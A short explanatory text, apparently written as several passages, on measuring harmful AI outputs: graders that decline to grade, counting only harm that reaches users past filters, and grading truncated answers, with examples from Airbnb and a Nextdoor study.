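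Some outputs never get a label. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers in 2025, it found that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one of the eight questions. A grader may be most likely to refuse the most harmful text, so counting ungraded outputs as harmless could miss the worst cases. Human reviewers should grade these outputs instead.

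The harm count should include only harmful outputs that reached users. If a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful outputs, the count on a day when the filter is on is 40. A company that counts every harmful output the model generated, blocked or not, would get 100 whether the filter was on or off and wrongly conclude that the filter does nothing. Counting only blocked outputs is also misleading, since that number may rise from one month to the next either because the filter improved or because attacks increased.

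In Airbnb's replay, the old assistant referred to actions that didn't exist, such as an invalid refund option, in 2.14% of cases, and the new one did so in none. Zhao and colleagues specify that this is the rate after the system's own checks, which log blocked attempts separately. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. In the second, filtering cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

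Some filters stop an answer partway through, after the user has read the beginning. The grader should then read exactly the part the user received, since a few sentences may be harmless or may already contain everything the user wanted.
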